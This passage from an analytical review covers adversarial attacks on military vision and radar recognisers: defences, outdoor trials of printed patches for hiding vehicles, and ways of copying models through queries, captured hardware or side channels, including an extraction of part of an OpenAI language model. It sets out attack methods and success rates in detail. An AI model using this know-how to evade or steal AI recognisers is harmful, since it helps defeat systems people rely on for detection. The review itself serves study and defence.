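*Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. A model that resists the attack its developers chose can therefore still fail against others.

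Attack strength also matters. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used models trained against changes of up to 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It took further models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests ImageNet classifiers at the same limit. TNO's overlay was twice as strong, so a high place in that ranking would not show that a model could withstand the overlay.

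Developers can train at a higher limit. In *ARMOR++*, a deepfake detector was adversarially trained at 8/255 and still classified 94.6 percent of clean pictures correctly. The agents' attack succeeded against it 20 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the strongest conventional attack. This is substantial protection, although the attacker could not see the model and the task was only to tell real pictures from fake ones.

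#### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, because a stronger attack may find changes that the training missed. In randomised smoothing, which does offer a guarantee, the defender adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer.

The guarantee works because an attacker's change only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the copies that the model could have received before the change are almost as likely after it, so the vote can't move very far. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the leading answer on at least a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half, no change shorter than R can alter the result:

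R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If σ is 0.25 and the model labels 99 percent of noisy copies "tank", R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. More noise would increase R if p stayed the same, but it also hides detail, which lowers p. A little noise could be enough to hide a vehicle that covers only a few pixels.

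Cohen and co-authors could guarantee a correct answer on 49 percent of ImageNet pictures against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. TNO's detector took frames of 800 by 800 pixels in three colour channels. If the overlay changes every value by 8/255, its length is about 43, more than 80 times that limit. The guarantee therefore covers strong changes to a few pixels or a very faint overlay, but does not cover the overlay TNO used.

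In the radar tests, smoothing reduced the success rate of projected gradient descent only from 79 to 77 percent, and that of the warping attack from 82 to 80 percent. Smoothing also requires running the model many times on each image, which is a burden on a small drone.

#### Changing the input

Another approach is to alter each picture before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of an added pattern. On the radar network, it reduced the success rate of projected gradient descent from 79 to 46 percent, about as much as adversarial training did. It hardly affected the warping attack, which still succeeded 79 percent of the time, because a smooth distortion survives compression.

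Random resizing changes the picture's size unpredictably to disturb the pattern. Against this defence, the agents' attack in *ARMOR++* succeeded 28 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the strongest conventional attack.

Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each picture in a fixed, secret order before training and use. This made their attacks much less effective at every level of attacker knowledge. But the model's accuracy fell by 20 percent, because this kind of network recognises objects from patterns in neighbouring pixels, which the shuffling destroys. The protection also lasts only as long as the order stays secret.

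#### Spare models

RAND also proposes keeping spare models. The developers split their training data, train a separate model on each part and put one into service. If they learn that an enemy has stolen it, they replace it with a spare whose parameters the enemy does not have, which turns the enemy's white-box attack into a black-box attack.

However, each model learns from less data. When three models were each trained on a third of CIFAR-10, their accuracy under the black-box attack was 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all of it. If that full model were stolen, its accuracy under attack would be 8 percent. Switching to a spare after a theft would therefore gain only 2 to 4 percentage points, and before any theft the defender would be using a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method only where a white-box attack is very likely.

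Mixing kinds of model doesn't necessarily prevent evasion. *Ares* (2022) simulated a contest between an attacker and a defender who had different combinations of ordinary and adversarially trained models, and the attacker generally won.

### Why tests must assume an informed attacker

A defence can appear to work because it blocks the attack used in the test. For example, the four-pixel recogniser from the mathematics section reports a tank when the score is above zero, and its tank picture, (0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3), scores 0.4. If the developers round every pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score, a very small change to a pixel has no effect. Every gradient is then zero, so the fast gradient sign method does not change the picture, and the test finds no successful attack.

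An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient. The weights give the same direction as before, and a step of 0.1 turns the picture into (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4). Rounding doesn't change these values, so the score is −0.2 and the recogniser misses the tank. The defence blocks one method of finding the change but doesn't make the recogniser any harder to fool.

An adaptive attack is designed around a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined whether thirteen published defences had been adequately tested. For each defence, the researchers looked in its paper for reasons it might fail, then built an attack that circumvented it. Some of the underlying techniques could still improve a model, according to the 2020 paper.

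The problem has continued with AI-Guardian, a later defence that applies a secret mask and pattern to each picture. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) reduced the accuracy of the developers' released models to zero. The attack also produced the attacker's chosen label 92 percent of the time. It changed pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, far more than TNO's overlay did. According to the paper, AI-Guardian's evaluation had departed from the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to avoiding such mistakes.

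Better testing lowers robustness scores even when testers do not tailor the attack to each defence. *Auto-ART* reports that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, on more than 50 defended models and found that earlier tests had often overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

Several of the results above come from limited tests. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of defences, warns against relying on the fast gradient sign method alone. RAND used that method to test pixel shuffling and spare models. *ARMOR++* did not adapt its attacks to either of the defences it tested, and says that a fuller test of random resizing should compute image changes that work on average over many sizes. The attack success rates it reports are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

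The adaptive test shows how much protection would remain if an enemy knew which defence a recogniser uses. A military developer cannot tell when an enemy has learned this from a captured drone or a published paper. Because enemies may seldom have this knowledge, it is also fair to measure performance against less informed attackers, as RAND did.

### DARPA's GARD programme

The largest American effort on these defences was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA set it up because existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks (DARPA, 2019). The programme aimed to develop defences that would withstand broad classes of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

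The clearest results on DARPA's *GARD* page are tools for testing. They include Armory, a platform on which researchers can run the same attacks on different defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, contributed photographs of real printed patches, and Google supplied simple sample defences for researchers to practise on. The page gives no figures for how well any defence worked.

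DARPA requested $10 million for its GARD programme in the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office. The budget documents, however, described current defences across the field as brittle, partly because of weak testing.

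Before GARD ended, its manager, Bruce Draper, said in *Episode 6*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, that he did not expect any one defence to stay perfect, and that a more robust system gives up some accuracy. He added that practice was ahead of theory, and that AI defences had no measure of security comparable to the length of an encryption key.

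## Outdoor trials of printed and painted patterns

The attacks on stored images relied on controlling every pixel, which an army cannot do with printed or painted patterns. The few teams that have tested printed patterns outdoors disagree about how much of the effect remains.

### What changes between the file and the surface

Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the printed colours 46 percent less saturated on average. Designing a patch with only printable colours had mixed results. Compared with a patch designed with ordinary digital colours, it did better against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel, and worse against two of four detectors, which draw boxes around objects.

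Viewing angle and distance reduced the patch's success far more than time of day did. A flat patch on a roof looks shorter in one direction as the camera moves away from the vertical, and at 60 degrees it looks half as long. In simulation, the printable patch defeated one of the segmentation models in 29 percent of views within 10 degrees of the vertical, 4 percent at 40 to 50 degrees, and none beyond 60. Across different times of day, the success rate varied only between 11 and 17 percent.

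The effect of distance follows from simple geometry. If f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels, a patch s metres wide at a distance of d metres covers this many pixels:

n = f · s/d

The simulated camera had a focal length of 711 pixels, so a patch 1.2 metres wide covers about 28 pixels at 30 metres and 7 pixels at 120 metres. Any detail finer than a pixel merges into an average colour. In views from almost straight overhead, Shrestha and colleagues found that the success rate fell from 69 percent at 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres.

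Movement blurs the pattern further. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second moves 15 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure, or nearly three pixels for the same camera at 40 metres. The simulation did not include motion blur, so its success rates may be too high for moving vehicles.

### Designing for many views

Attackers try to compensate by simulating these changes while they compute the pattern. The method, expectation over transformation, comes from Anish Athalye and co-authors, who used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle. For hiding a vehicle, it looks for the pattern P that solves:

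minimise over P the average of S(t(x, P)) over random pictures x and random changes t

S is the model's score for the vehicle. Each t places the pattern in the picture at a random size, angle and brightness, and may also simulate the effects of printing.

Against the four-pixel recogniser from the mathematics section, a pattern designed to work in two positions is weaker than one designed for a single position. With ε = 0.1, the best single-position pattern lowers the score by 0.6 if it lands correctly but raises it by 0.6 if it lands one pixel to the side. If both positions are equally likely, the pattern with the lowest average score is (−0.1, 0, +0.1, 0), which lowers the score by 0.1 in either position. The tank still scores 0.3, and the recogniser reports it.

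Shrestha and colleagues measured the same loss of effectiveness on 24 overhead pictures. A printable patch designed for a single picture always succeeded on that picture, while one patch designed to work on all vehicles succeeded on 42 percent of them.

Simulating more kinds of change does not always make a patch more effective. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added rain, fog and snow to the simulation while designing a roof patch. The resulting patch reduced the detector's confidence by 54 percent, compared with 73 percent without simulated weather, and they concluded that simulating weather was unnecessary. Measured by mAP, however, the patch designed with weather was slightly more effective, lowering the detector's score to 4 percent instead of 6.

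### RAND's Jeep trial

Zhang and colleagues used a drone to film a Jeep Wrangler on a desert property in California, from ground level up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attacked three detectors whose parameters they knew. All three used Faster R-CNN, a common design, but the team had trained them on different images: satellite images, aerial photographs of cars, and drone images of a Humvee in the desert.

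Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, give the technical details of what appears to be the same trial. They used a published attack by Mark Lee and Zico Kolter, which adjusts a patch to increase the detector's total error. Before printing anything, they inserted patches digitally into test images. These are the results for the larger patch, 320 pixels wide, using a stricter form of mAP that demands closer-fitting boxes:

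| Training images | mAP, no patch (%) | mAP, random patch (%) | mAP, computed patch (%) | Recall, no patch (%) | Recall, computed patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 5 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Aerial photographs of cars | 45 | 27 | 0 | 62 | 1 |
| Drone pictures of a Humvee | 71 | 71 | 2 | 77 | 73 |

The digital attacks reduced mAP to nearly zero, which Zhang and colleagues summarise as reducing detection rates to nearly zero. However, the Humvee detector's recall hardly changed, and it still drew boxes around most of the Humvees. Its mAP fell because the patch also produced many false boxes. The satellite detector was poor even without an attack.

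The team then printed patches on fabric and on sheets of paper up to four feet (1.2 metres) square. They fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches disturbed the detectors up to a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), where a detector might draw two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Above that height, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly and the effect stopped.

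Hartnett and colleagues are more critical, saying they could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended. The accounts are compatible if splitting the Jeep into two boxes doesn't count as success, since an operator would still have known that something was there.

Simple checks narrow down the cause. In close-up phone photographs, the printed patches did produce false boxes, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. A patch inserted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the scenery was not the cause. But in one digital test, shrinking the patch to 89.5 percent of its size eliminated the effect.

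The patch size changed much more outdoors. At the satellite images' resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, a patch 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres wide on the ground, but the team printed it 40 times smaller. They designed only one patch to work over a range of sizes, from half to double, and it did no better than the others.

Zhang and colleagues infer that hiding something from a distant aircraft would take a patch at least as large as a football field, which rules out hiding moving vehicles. That estimate depends on the lens, because a telephoto lens that gives a distant vehicle more pixels also gives more pixels to the patch on its roof. The attacker's main difficulty is that a detector may recognise a vehicle from fewer pixels than the pattern needs to work.

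### Cars, aircraft and scale models

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars with printed patches on their roofs or on the ground around them. They report that the patches significantly reduced the detector's performance. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to this paper, so the two papers count as one trial.

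Woo and Lee describe a trial with cameras about 40 metres up, at the height of a ten-storey building, and on a drone at about 60 metres. The detector was a YOLOv3 whose parameters the attackers knew. On a street, roof patches reduced the detector's average confidence that an object was present to between 20 and 34 percent of its value without the patch. In a car park, the range was 21 to 75 percent. Strips around the car reduced confidence only to 43 and 75 percent on the street, although they had worked better than the roof patch in digital tests. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch keeps its position on a moving car, while small placement errors make the strips less effective.

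Lower confidence does not always hide a car. If a car normally scores 0.95 and the cut-off is 0.5, a reduction to 20 percent of the normal score gives 0.19, and the detector misses the car. A reduction to 75 percent gives 0.71, and the detector still reports it. An average score can also combine frames in which the detector missed the car with frames in which it did not.

Most work on parked aircraft has been done digitally. In 2020 Richard den Hollander and co-authors proposed laying patches on large military assets such as aircraft, which are hard to cover with camouflage nets. Du and colleagues note that den Hollander's team tested the attack only digitally and never printed the patches. The variation in aircraft size is a particular problem, because a patch small enough for a fighter may be too small to affect the detection of a transport plane.

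A thermal camera records emitted heat, so colours that look very different to the eye may look the same in its image. An attacker would have to create the pattern by varying the surface's temperature or material. Van Lier and colleagues avoided this problem in their infrared test on military vehicles because they applied the overlay digitally.

The 2026 trial by Shrestha and colleagues used two die-cast model vehicles, which they photographed with and without a printed decal from distances scaled to match a drone's view. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. They calculate that the true success rate could still be as high as 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence:

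1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

The simulation had predicted 12 percent, so the trial could not show whether printing had weakened the attack. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position tend to give the same result, seven is a more accurate sample size, and the limit rises to about 35 percent.

None of these trials used a full-sized military vehicle. In 2025, Liezenga and colleagues called for military data sets that include physical patches in operational settings, though they acknowledged that collecting such data takes a great deal of time and effort.

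### Why the results disagree

| | Jeep (Zhang and colleagues) | Cars (Du and colleagues, Woo and Lee) | Scale models (Shrestha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0–120 m | About 40 and 60 m | Equivalent to 21–49 m |
| Patch | Up to 1.2 × 1.2 m | 1.2 × 0.8 m on the roof, or strips of 3.2 × 0.2 m | Equivalent to 2 × 2 m |
| Detector | Three versions of Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet |
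| Attacker's knowledge | White-box | White-box | White-box |
| Aim of the pattern | Increase the detector's total error | Lower the car's score | Lower the vehicle's score |
| Outdoor or scale-model result | Some disturbance up to about 30 m | Confidence reduced to 20–75% of normal | No success in 21 pairs |

The aim of the patterns explains the difference better than height alone, since the patches on cars had an effect from 40 and 60 metres, above the limit in the Jeep trial. The Jeep patches were designed to increase the detector's total error, which false boxes were enough to do, whereas the car patches were designed to lower the detector's score for the car itself. The designers of the car patches also simulated changes in size, rotation and brightness, while most of the Jeep patches had no such preparation.

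The trials also measured success differently. A patch that halved a detector's confidence would look effective in the car trial, but would count as a failure in the other two if the detector still drew a box around the object.

Part of the effect on cars may have come simply from covering the roof. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random roof patch reduced mAP from 56 to 20 percent, which is more than two thirds of the drop caused by the computed patch, which reduced it to 6 percent. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, an ordinary design of the same size accounted for between half and nine tenths of the detectors' failures. The outdoor results for cars include no such comparison.

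The Jeep trial is therefore good evidence that an army can't print a published attack and expect it to work, but weaker evidence against a patch designed for the right vehicle, height and camera. The car trial shows that such a patch can lower a detector's confidence, but only with full knowledge of the detector. Van Etten (2022) notes that most successful demonstrations used fairly uniform images and a single class of object, which is an easier setting than a mixed battlefield.

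A patch that fools a detector may still reveal the vehicle. IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* reports that such patches are themselves easy to find, and questions whether they count as camouflage. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tried more practical designs with fewer colours and coarser patterns, and found that these limits reduced their effectiveness.

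### Tracking a vehicle through video

Zhang and colleagues argue that even an almost perfect patch would fail against video. If it succeeds in 99 percent of frames, the detector finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average. At 30 frames per second, the average time between detections is:

100/30 ≈ 3.3 seconds

If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of escaping detection for ten seconds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and the chance of escaping for a minute is practically zero.

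Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same view, so the patch tends to succeed or fail in all of them. If the view stays much the same for one second at a time, and the patch fails in 1 percent of those seconds, the detector finds the vehicle in 1 percent of all frames. At 30 frames per second, those frames come in bursts of 30. The average wait for a detection is about 100 seconds, and the vehicle has a 55 percent chance (0.99⁶⁰) of crossing a one-minute video undetected.

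Independent errors would not necessarily make tracking easier. To avoid following false alarms, a tracker might require three detections within five frames. If each frame independently had a 1 percent chance of a detection, the tracker would confirm the vehicle about once every hour and a half. If the detections came in one-second bursts, it would confirm the vehicle at the start of each burst. A tracker that accepts isolated detections could respond every few seconds, but it would also respond to isolated false alarms.

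RAND's figure of 3.3 seconds therefore only illustrates how video can help, and the real interval depends on how long the patch keeps working as the view changes. The assumed success rate of 99 percent is far higher than the outdoor trials support. A drone that circles a vehicle sees it from new angles and distances sooner than one that follows directly behind, which should shorten the runs of missed frames.

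### Detection at several scales

Because the Jeep patches were very sensitive to size, Zhang and colleagues recommend running the detector on enlarged and reduced copies of each picture, or using separate models for targets of different sizes. If the detector finds a vehicle in one copy but not in another, the system can flag the picture for a person to check.

The digital test supports this idea, since a small reduction in size defeated the patch. However, that patch was easy to defeat, and an attacker who knows about the defence can design the pattern for the same sizes. The Jeep trial included only one patch designed over different sizes, and that patch failed outdoors anyway, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the defence would work against an effective patch.

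Checking more rescaled copies of an image takes more computing power and gives the detector more chances to draw a false box. A system that accepts a detection at any scale will miss fewer vehicles but raise more false alarms than one that requires agreement between scales. Requiring agreement also means that an attacker has to defeat fewer copies.

### Combining different sensors

A printed patch should not affect radar or intercepted radio signals, so sensor fusion, which combines detections from different kinds of sensor, should make hiding harder. Zhang and colleagues recommend fusion but did not test it in the Jeep trial.

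A patch's effect on detection depends partly on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose a camera detects a vehicle 90 percent of the time, radar 80 percent and a radio receiver 50 percent, and their errors are independent. If at least two must agree, the system detects the vehicle 85 percent of the time. A patch that completely defeats the camera reduces this to 40 percent. If the crew also keeps radio silence, the rate falls to zero, even though the radar still detects the vehicle 80 percent of the time. Accepting any one sensor's detection would keep the rate at 80 percent, but the system would then also report every sensor's false alarms.

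The other sensors also have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues tested software that identifies speakers in recordings and found that its average accuracy was 82 percent. A computed attack reduced this to 70 percent, but lowering the recording's sampling rate by 10 percent reduced it to 32 percent. A crude change to the signal could therefore disable one of the sensors meant to compensate when an attack defeats the camera.

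A system with several sensors can fail without any attack. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Zhang and colleagues draw on the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, which traced how the software classified her before the crash.

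In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of the woman at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her earlier positions. When it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. It therefore had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path, even though its sensors had detected her. Zhang and colleagues infer that the software relied on each sensor's detections as they arrived instead of combining them. They add that a majority vote could also have failed, because two of the three sensors did not identify her correctly.

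Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems likewise match each new detection to known objects by position and movement, regardless of its label. Otherwise, a pattern that made a recogniser alternate between "tank" and "lorry" could interrupt tracking without hiding the vehicle.

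## Experiments on copying a model through queries or captured hardware

The experimenters in the outdoor trials already knew the detectors' parameters. An enemy would first have to recover the parameters or build a close substitute for the detector, either by querying it and recording its outputs or by capturing the hardware that runs it.

### What an attacker might try to recover

Exact parameters are the hardest to recover. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) presented what it called the first practical attack that calculates a network's weights directly from its outputs. Researchers have since extended such attacks to deeper networks, but those networks are still tiny, and recovering one from labels alone takes billions of queries.

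Most attackers would settle for a copy that behaves like the target. Experimenters measure the copy's accuracy, which is how often its answers are right, and its agreement with the target (fidelity), which is how often the two give the same answer, right or wrong. These scores can differ considerably. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) made a copy that labelled 83 percent of test pictures correctly, slightly more than the original's 81 percent, but the two models agreed on only 73 percent.

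*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) calls copying a model for accuracy "theft-motivated" and copying it for agreement with the original "reconnaissance-motivated". An army that wants a free recogniser needs an accurate copy, while an army trying to evade an enemy's recogniser needs a copy that agrees with it, because the army has to predict that recogniser's mistakes.

An army that wants to hide its tanks may not need a copy of the recogniser. It may be enough to know which cues the recogniser reacts to, such as a long gun barrel or a hot engine. Learning these cues is the easiest aim to pursue in the field, but laboratory work on extraction has concentrated on recovering parameters and making copies.

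### Making a copy

The attacker collects unlabelled pictures of the kind the target model was designed for, sends some to the model and records its outputs. The attacker then trains a surrogate model, using those outputs as labels. To improve the surrogate, the attacker finds pictures it classifies with low confidence, sends those to the target model and trains the surrogate again with the new outputs. Such pictures usually lie near the surrogate's decision boundary, where new labels correct it most.

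Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MEAOD*, used this procedure on object detectors. For each box that the surrogate drew, they scored its uncertainty about the label:

u = c · (1 − (p₁ − p₂))²

Here c is the surrogate's confidence that the box contains any object, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely labels. Suppose c is 1. If the surrogate gives "tank" 0.48 and "lorry" 0.45, u is about 0.94, and the picture is worth a query. If it gives them 0.95 and 0.03, u is less than 0.01. Li and colleagues multiplied u by a measure of how much the surrogate's overlapping boxes differed in where they placed the object, then added up the results for the whole picture.

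They also searched the internet for objects that were rare in their collection. To find objects the target had missed, they ran the surrogate on each picture at several sizes and added any object it detected consistently. The full method helped moderately. On everyday photographs, it produced a copy that reached 71 percent of the target's mAP, compared with 62 percent for a copy trained on randomly chosen pictures.

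The choice of query pictures matters even more for detectors than for classifiers. A classifier labels every picture, so an attacker can learn something even from unrelated photographs, whereas a detector usually returns nothing for unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues therefore expect copying to be harder where suitable pictures are secret. An army copying an opponent's recogniser has an advantage because the opponent built it to find that army's own vehicles, which the army can photograph freely, though it may lack pictures from the right sensor.

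### Query counts and results

The early attacks on spam filters and Amazon's prediction service copied simple models. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) describes how researchers moved on to deep networks. Correia-Silva and co-authors copied classifiers of facial expressions, objects and pedestrian crossings, partly with pictures unrelated to the task. Orekondy and co-authors developed Knockoff Nets, which trains a copy on public photographs labelled by the target. Krishna and co-authors copied models based on BERT, an early language model, by sending them random sequences of words.

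Raj and Varma tested newer image classifiers. Their attacker sent 5,000 pictures chosen at random from ImageNet and saw only the labels returned. The best copy agreed with its target on 94 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures, but agreement was only about 60 percent on harder sets with 67 or 256 classes.

In these tests, the attacker and the defender both started with ViT-L/16, a large public vision transformer, and trained only its last layer. The attacker may therefore have already had almost all of the target except that layer. Against ResNet-18, a smaller and older network, the same attacker reached only 73 percent on CIFAR-10. Raj and Varma conclude that models built on large public networks are easier to copy.

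That difference may come partly from the accuracy of the targets, since the ResNet-18 was wrong on 19 percent of the pictures and errors are hard for a copy to reproduce. When Raj and Varma trained every layer of the targets, copies of the ResNets labelled 92 to 95 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and copies of the transformers 91 to 95 percent. They report that the transformer copies still agreed with their targets more often than the ResNet copies did. A military recogniser that uses a public model with few changes would be the most exposed, if the enemy can guess which model it uses.

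With 10,000 queries, Li and colleagues' copies of detectors reached 65 to 85 percent of their targets' mean average precision (mAP). Knowing the target's design made little difference. The highest ratio came from copying the weakest of the driving-scene targets, which had an mAP of 62 percent, so the copy needed an mAP of only 52 percent to reach that ratio. More queries raised the ratio until it levelled off at about 86 percent. The copies also did better when the attacker ignored rare categories, which would suit an enemy that only wants to know how the detector responds to the enemy's own tanks.

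| Experiment | Target | What the attacker received | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaled and colleagues | ResNet-34, house numbers | Probabilities | 15,000 | 58% agreement |
| Khaled and colleagues | ResNet-34, house numbers | Probabilities | 50,000 | 85% agreement |
| Raj and Varma | ViT-L/16, CIFAR-10 | Labels | 5,000 | 94% agreement |
| Raj and Varma | ViT-L/16, 67 indoor scenes | Labels | 5,000 | 61% agreement |
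| Li and colleagues | YOLOv5, driving scenes | Boxes, labels and confidence | 10,000 | 81% of target's mAP |
| Li and colleagues | YOLOv7, everyday photographs | Boxes, labels and confidence | 10,000 | 65% of target's mAP |

The detector figures are not agreement rates, since two detectors with similar mAP can miss different vehicles.

Published query counts can also be misleading. *CaBaGe* (2024) found that the code for another attack, IDEAL, sent 162 times as many queries as reported on the CIFAR sets and twice as many on others, because the IDEAL paper counted several altered versions of a picture as one query. Methods have still improved. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) used 0.5 percent as many queries as an older method that generated its own pictures, and its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 50 percentage points more accurate than the older method's copy.

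In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and co-authors describe how they recovered the exact final layer of two small OpenAI language models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They used probabilities that the service returned with its answers, and OpenAI then changed the service to make this harder. They did not recover the rest of either model. Commercial campaigns that train rival models on a language model's answers aim to copy its abilities, which does not require recovering any layer exactly.

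### Radar and overhead imagery

No published experiment appears to have copied a SAR or overhead-imagery recogniser through queries. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) explains that existing attacks on SAR recognisers use either the target itself or a surrogate trained on the same data, which gives the attacker knowledge an enemy would rarely have.

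*An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* (2022), from China's National University of Defense Technology, instead assumed an attacker who lacks the training data, cannot query the target model, and knows only public facts about the radar, such as its frequency and resolution. The researchers trained surrogate models on SARSIM, a set of radar images simulated from computer models of vehicles, and used them to compute a single overlay for all targets.

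The researchers tested the overlay on eight networks trained on real MSTAR images, using 1,000 images that all eight had classified correctly. On average, it changed a network's answer on 64.6 percent of the images. They added the overlay digitally, with a pixel limit of 16/255, twice the limit in TNO's overlay experiment. SARSIM's creators had designed it to match the published details of MSTAR, so an enemy would probably have a less accurate simulation of an unfamiliar radar.

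*Enhancing SAR ATR Systems Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) reports further improvements in attacks based on simulated images. An army with detailed models of its own vehicles may find such attacks more practical than querying the enemy's radar recogniser, which it might never have the chance to do.

### From a copy to an evasion attack

Khaled and colleagues recount how Nicolas Papernot and co-authors copied a model to prepare an evasion attack on it. They started with a small set of images, used the copy's gradients to find new ones near the decision boundary, and had the target model label them. They then used the copy to make adversarial examples that also fooled the target.

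*QAIR* (2021) attacked an image-search system in a similar way. The attacker used the pictures returned for each query as the next queries. Four rounds took 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries, which was enough to train a surrogate to support evasion. The attacker needed no pictures from the system's collection beforehand.

A high agreement rate does not guarantee that evasion attacks will transfer. Suppose one recogniser identifies tanks by their tracks and another by their barrels. If every tank in the test pictures shows both, the two agree on every picture, yet covering the tracks fools only the first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their copies do not learn enough about the target's decision boundary to reproduce some of its special behaviour. They measured how well the copies detect objects but did not test how well attacks transfer from them.

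However, a poor copy can be enough for an evasion attack. RAND built a surrogate without querying the target, and the attack it supported was almost as strong as a white-box attack, though the target was a small classifier of everyday pictures. The copy must rely on the same features as the target around the vehicle the attacker wants to hide, but it can differ greatly elsewhere.

#### Copying adversarially trained models

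Adversarial training protects against evasion, but Khaled and colleagues found that it can make a model easier to copy. They trained classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with and without adversarial examples. They then copied them with Knockoff Nets, using the probabilities the targets returned. The SVHN results compare one ordinary target with eight adversarially trained ones:

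| Queries | Agreement with ordinary target (%) | Agreement with adversarially trained targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.5 | 59.7–65.8 |
| 25,000 | 72.0 | 72.6–78.7 |
| 50,000 | 84.8 | 84.6–87.4 |

Copies of adversarially trained models agreed with the originals up to 1.2 times as often as copies of ordinary models did. The advantage was largest with few queries and almost disappeared with many. The copies also resisted adversarial examples better, so an attacker gained some of the protection of adversarial training without doing it.

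Khaled and colleagues used a mild form of adversarial training. They computed adversarial examples once, added them to the training set and retrained, whereas stronger methods generate new attacks on the model throughout training. Their copying method also needed probabilities, so the effect might be different when an attacker sees only labels. The later experiments by Raj and Varma and by Li and colleagues did not compare ordinary and adversarially trained targets, so they do not show whether the effect is general. The SVHN gain of at most about eight percentage points is a weak reason to give up adversarial training on a recogniser that an enemy can hardly query.

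### Captured hardware

An enemy that captures a working drone may be able to read the model from the drone's storage. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) calls this direct model theft and reserves "extraction" for copying through queries. Direct theft gives the attacker the exact parameters, however large the network is.

Smartphones provide the best evidence of how often models can be extracted from a device. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Zhichuang Sun et al., 2021) examined about 1,500 Android apps that contained machine-learning models and found that about 41 percent did not protect them. The researchers extracted models from 66 percent of the apps that did, often because an app has to decrypt its model in memory before running it. Military equipment should be better protected than a phone app, but it has the same problem if the decrypted weights pass through ordinary memory.

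If the storage is unreadable but the drone still runs, the enemy can query its model as a black box. The enemy would have to feed pictures into the system or show them to the camera, and find where the system outputs its detections. At 30 pictures a second, 10,000 queries would take less than six minutes.

An attacker can also infer the network from side channels, such as a processor's power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing, which depend on the calculations it performs. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) describes a group of model-stealing attacks that require access to such measurements.

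How much researchers have recovered depends on the device and on how close they could get to it:

- In *CSI NN*, from 2019, Lejla Batina and co-authors placed an electromagnetic probe near simple microcontrollers running small networks. Knowing the inputs, they recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights. Their copy was almost exactly as accurate as the original.
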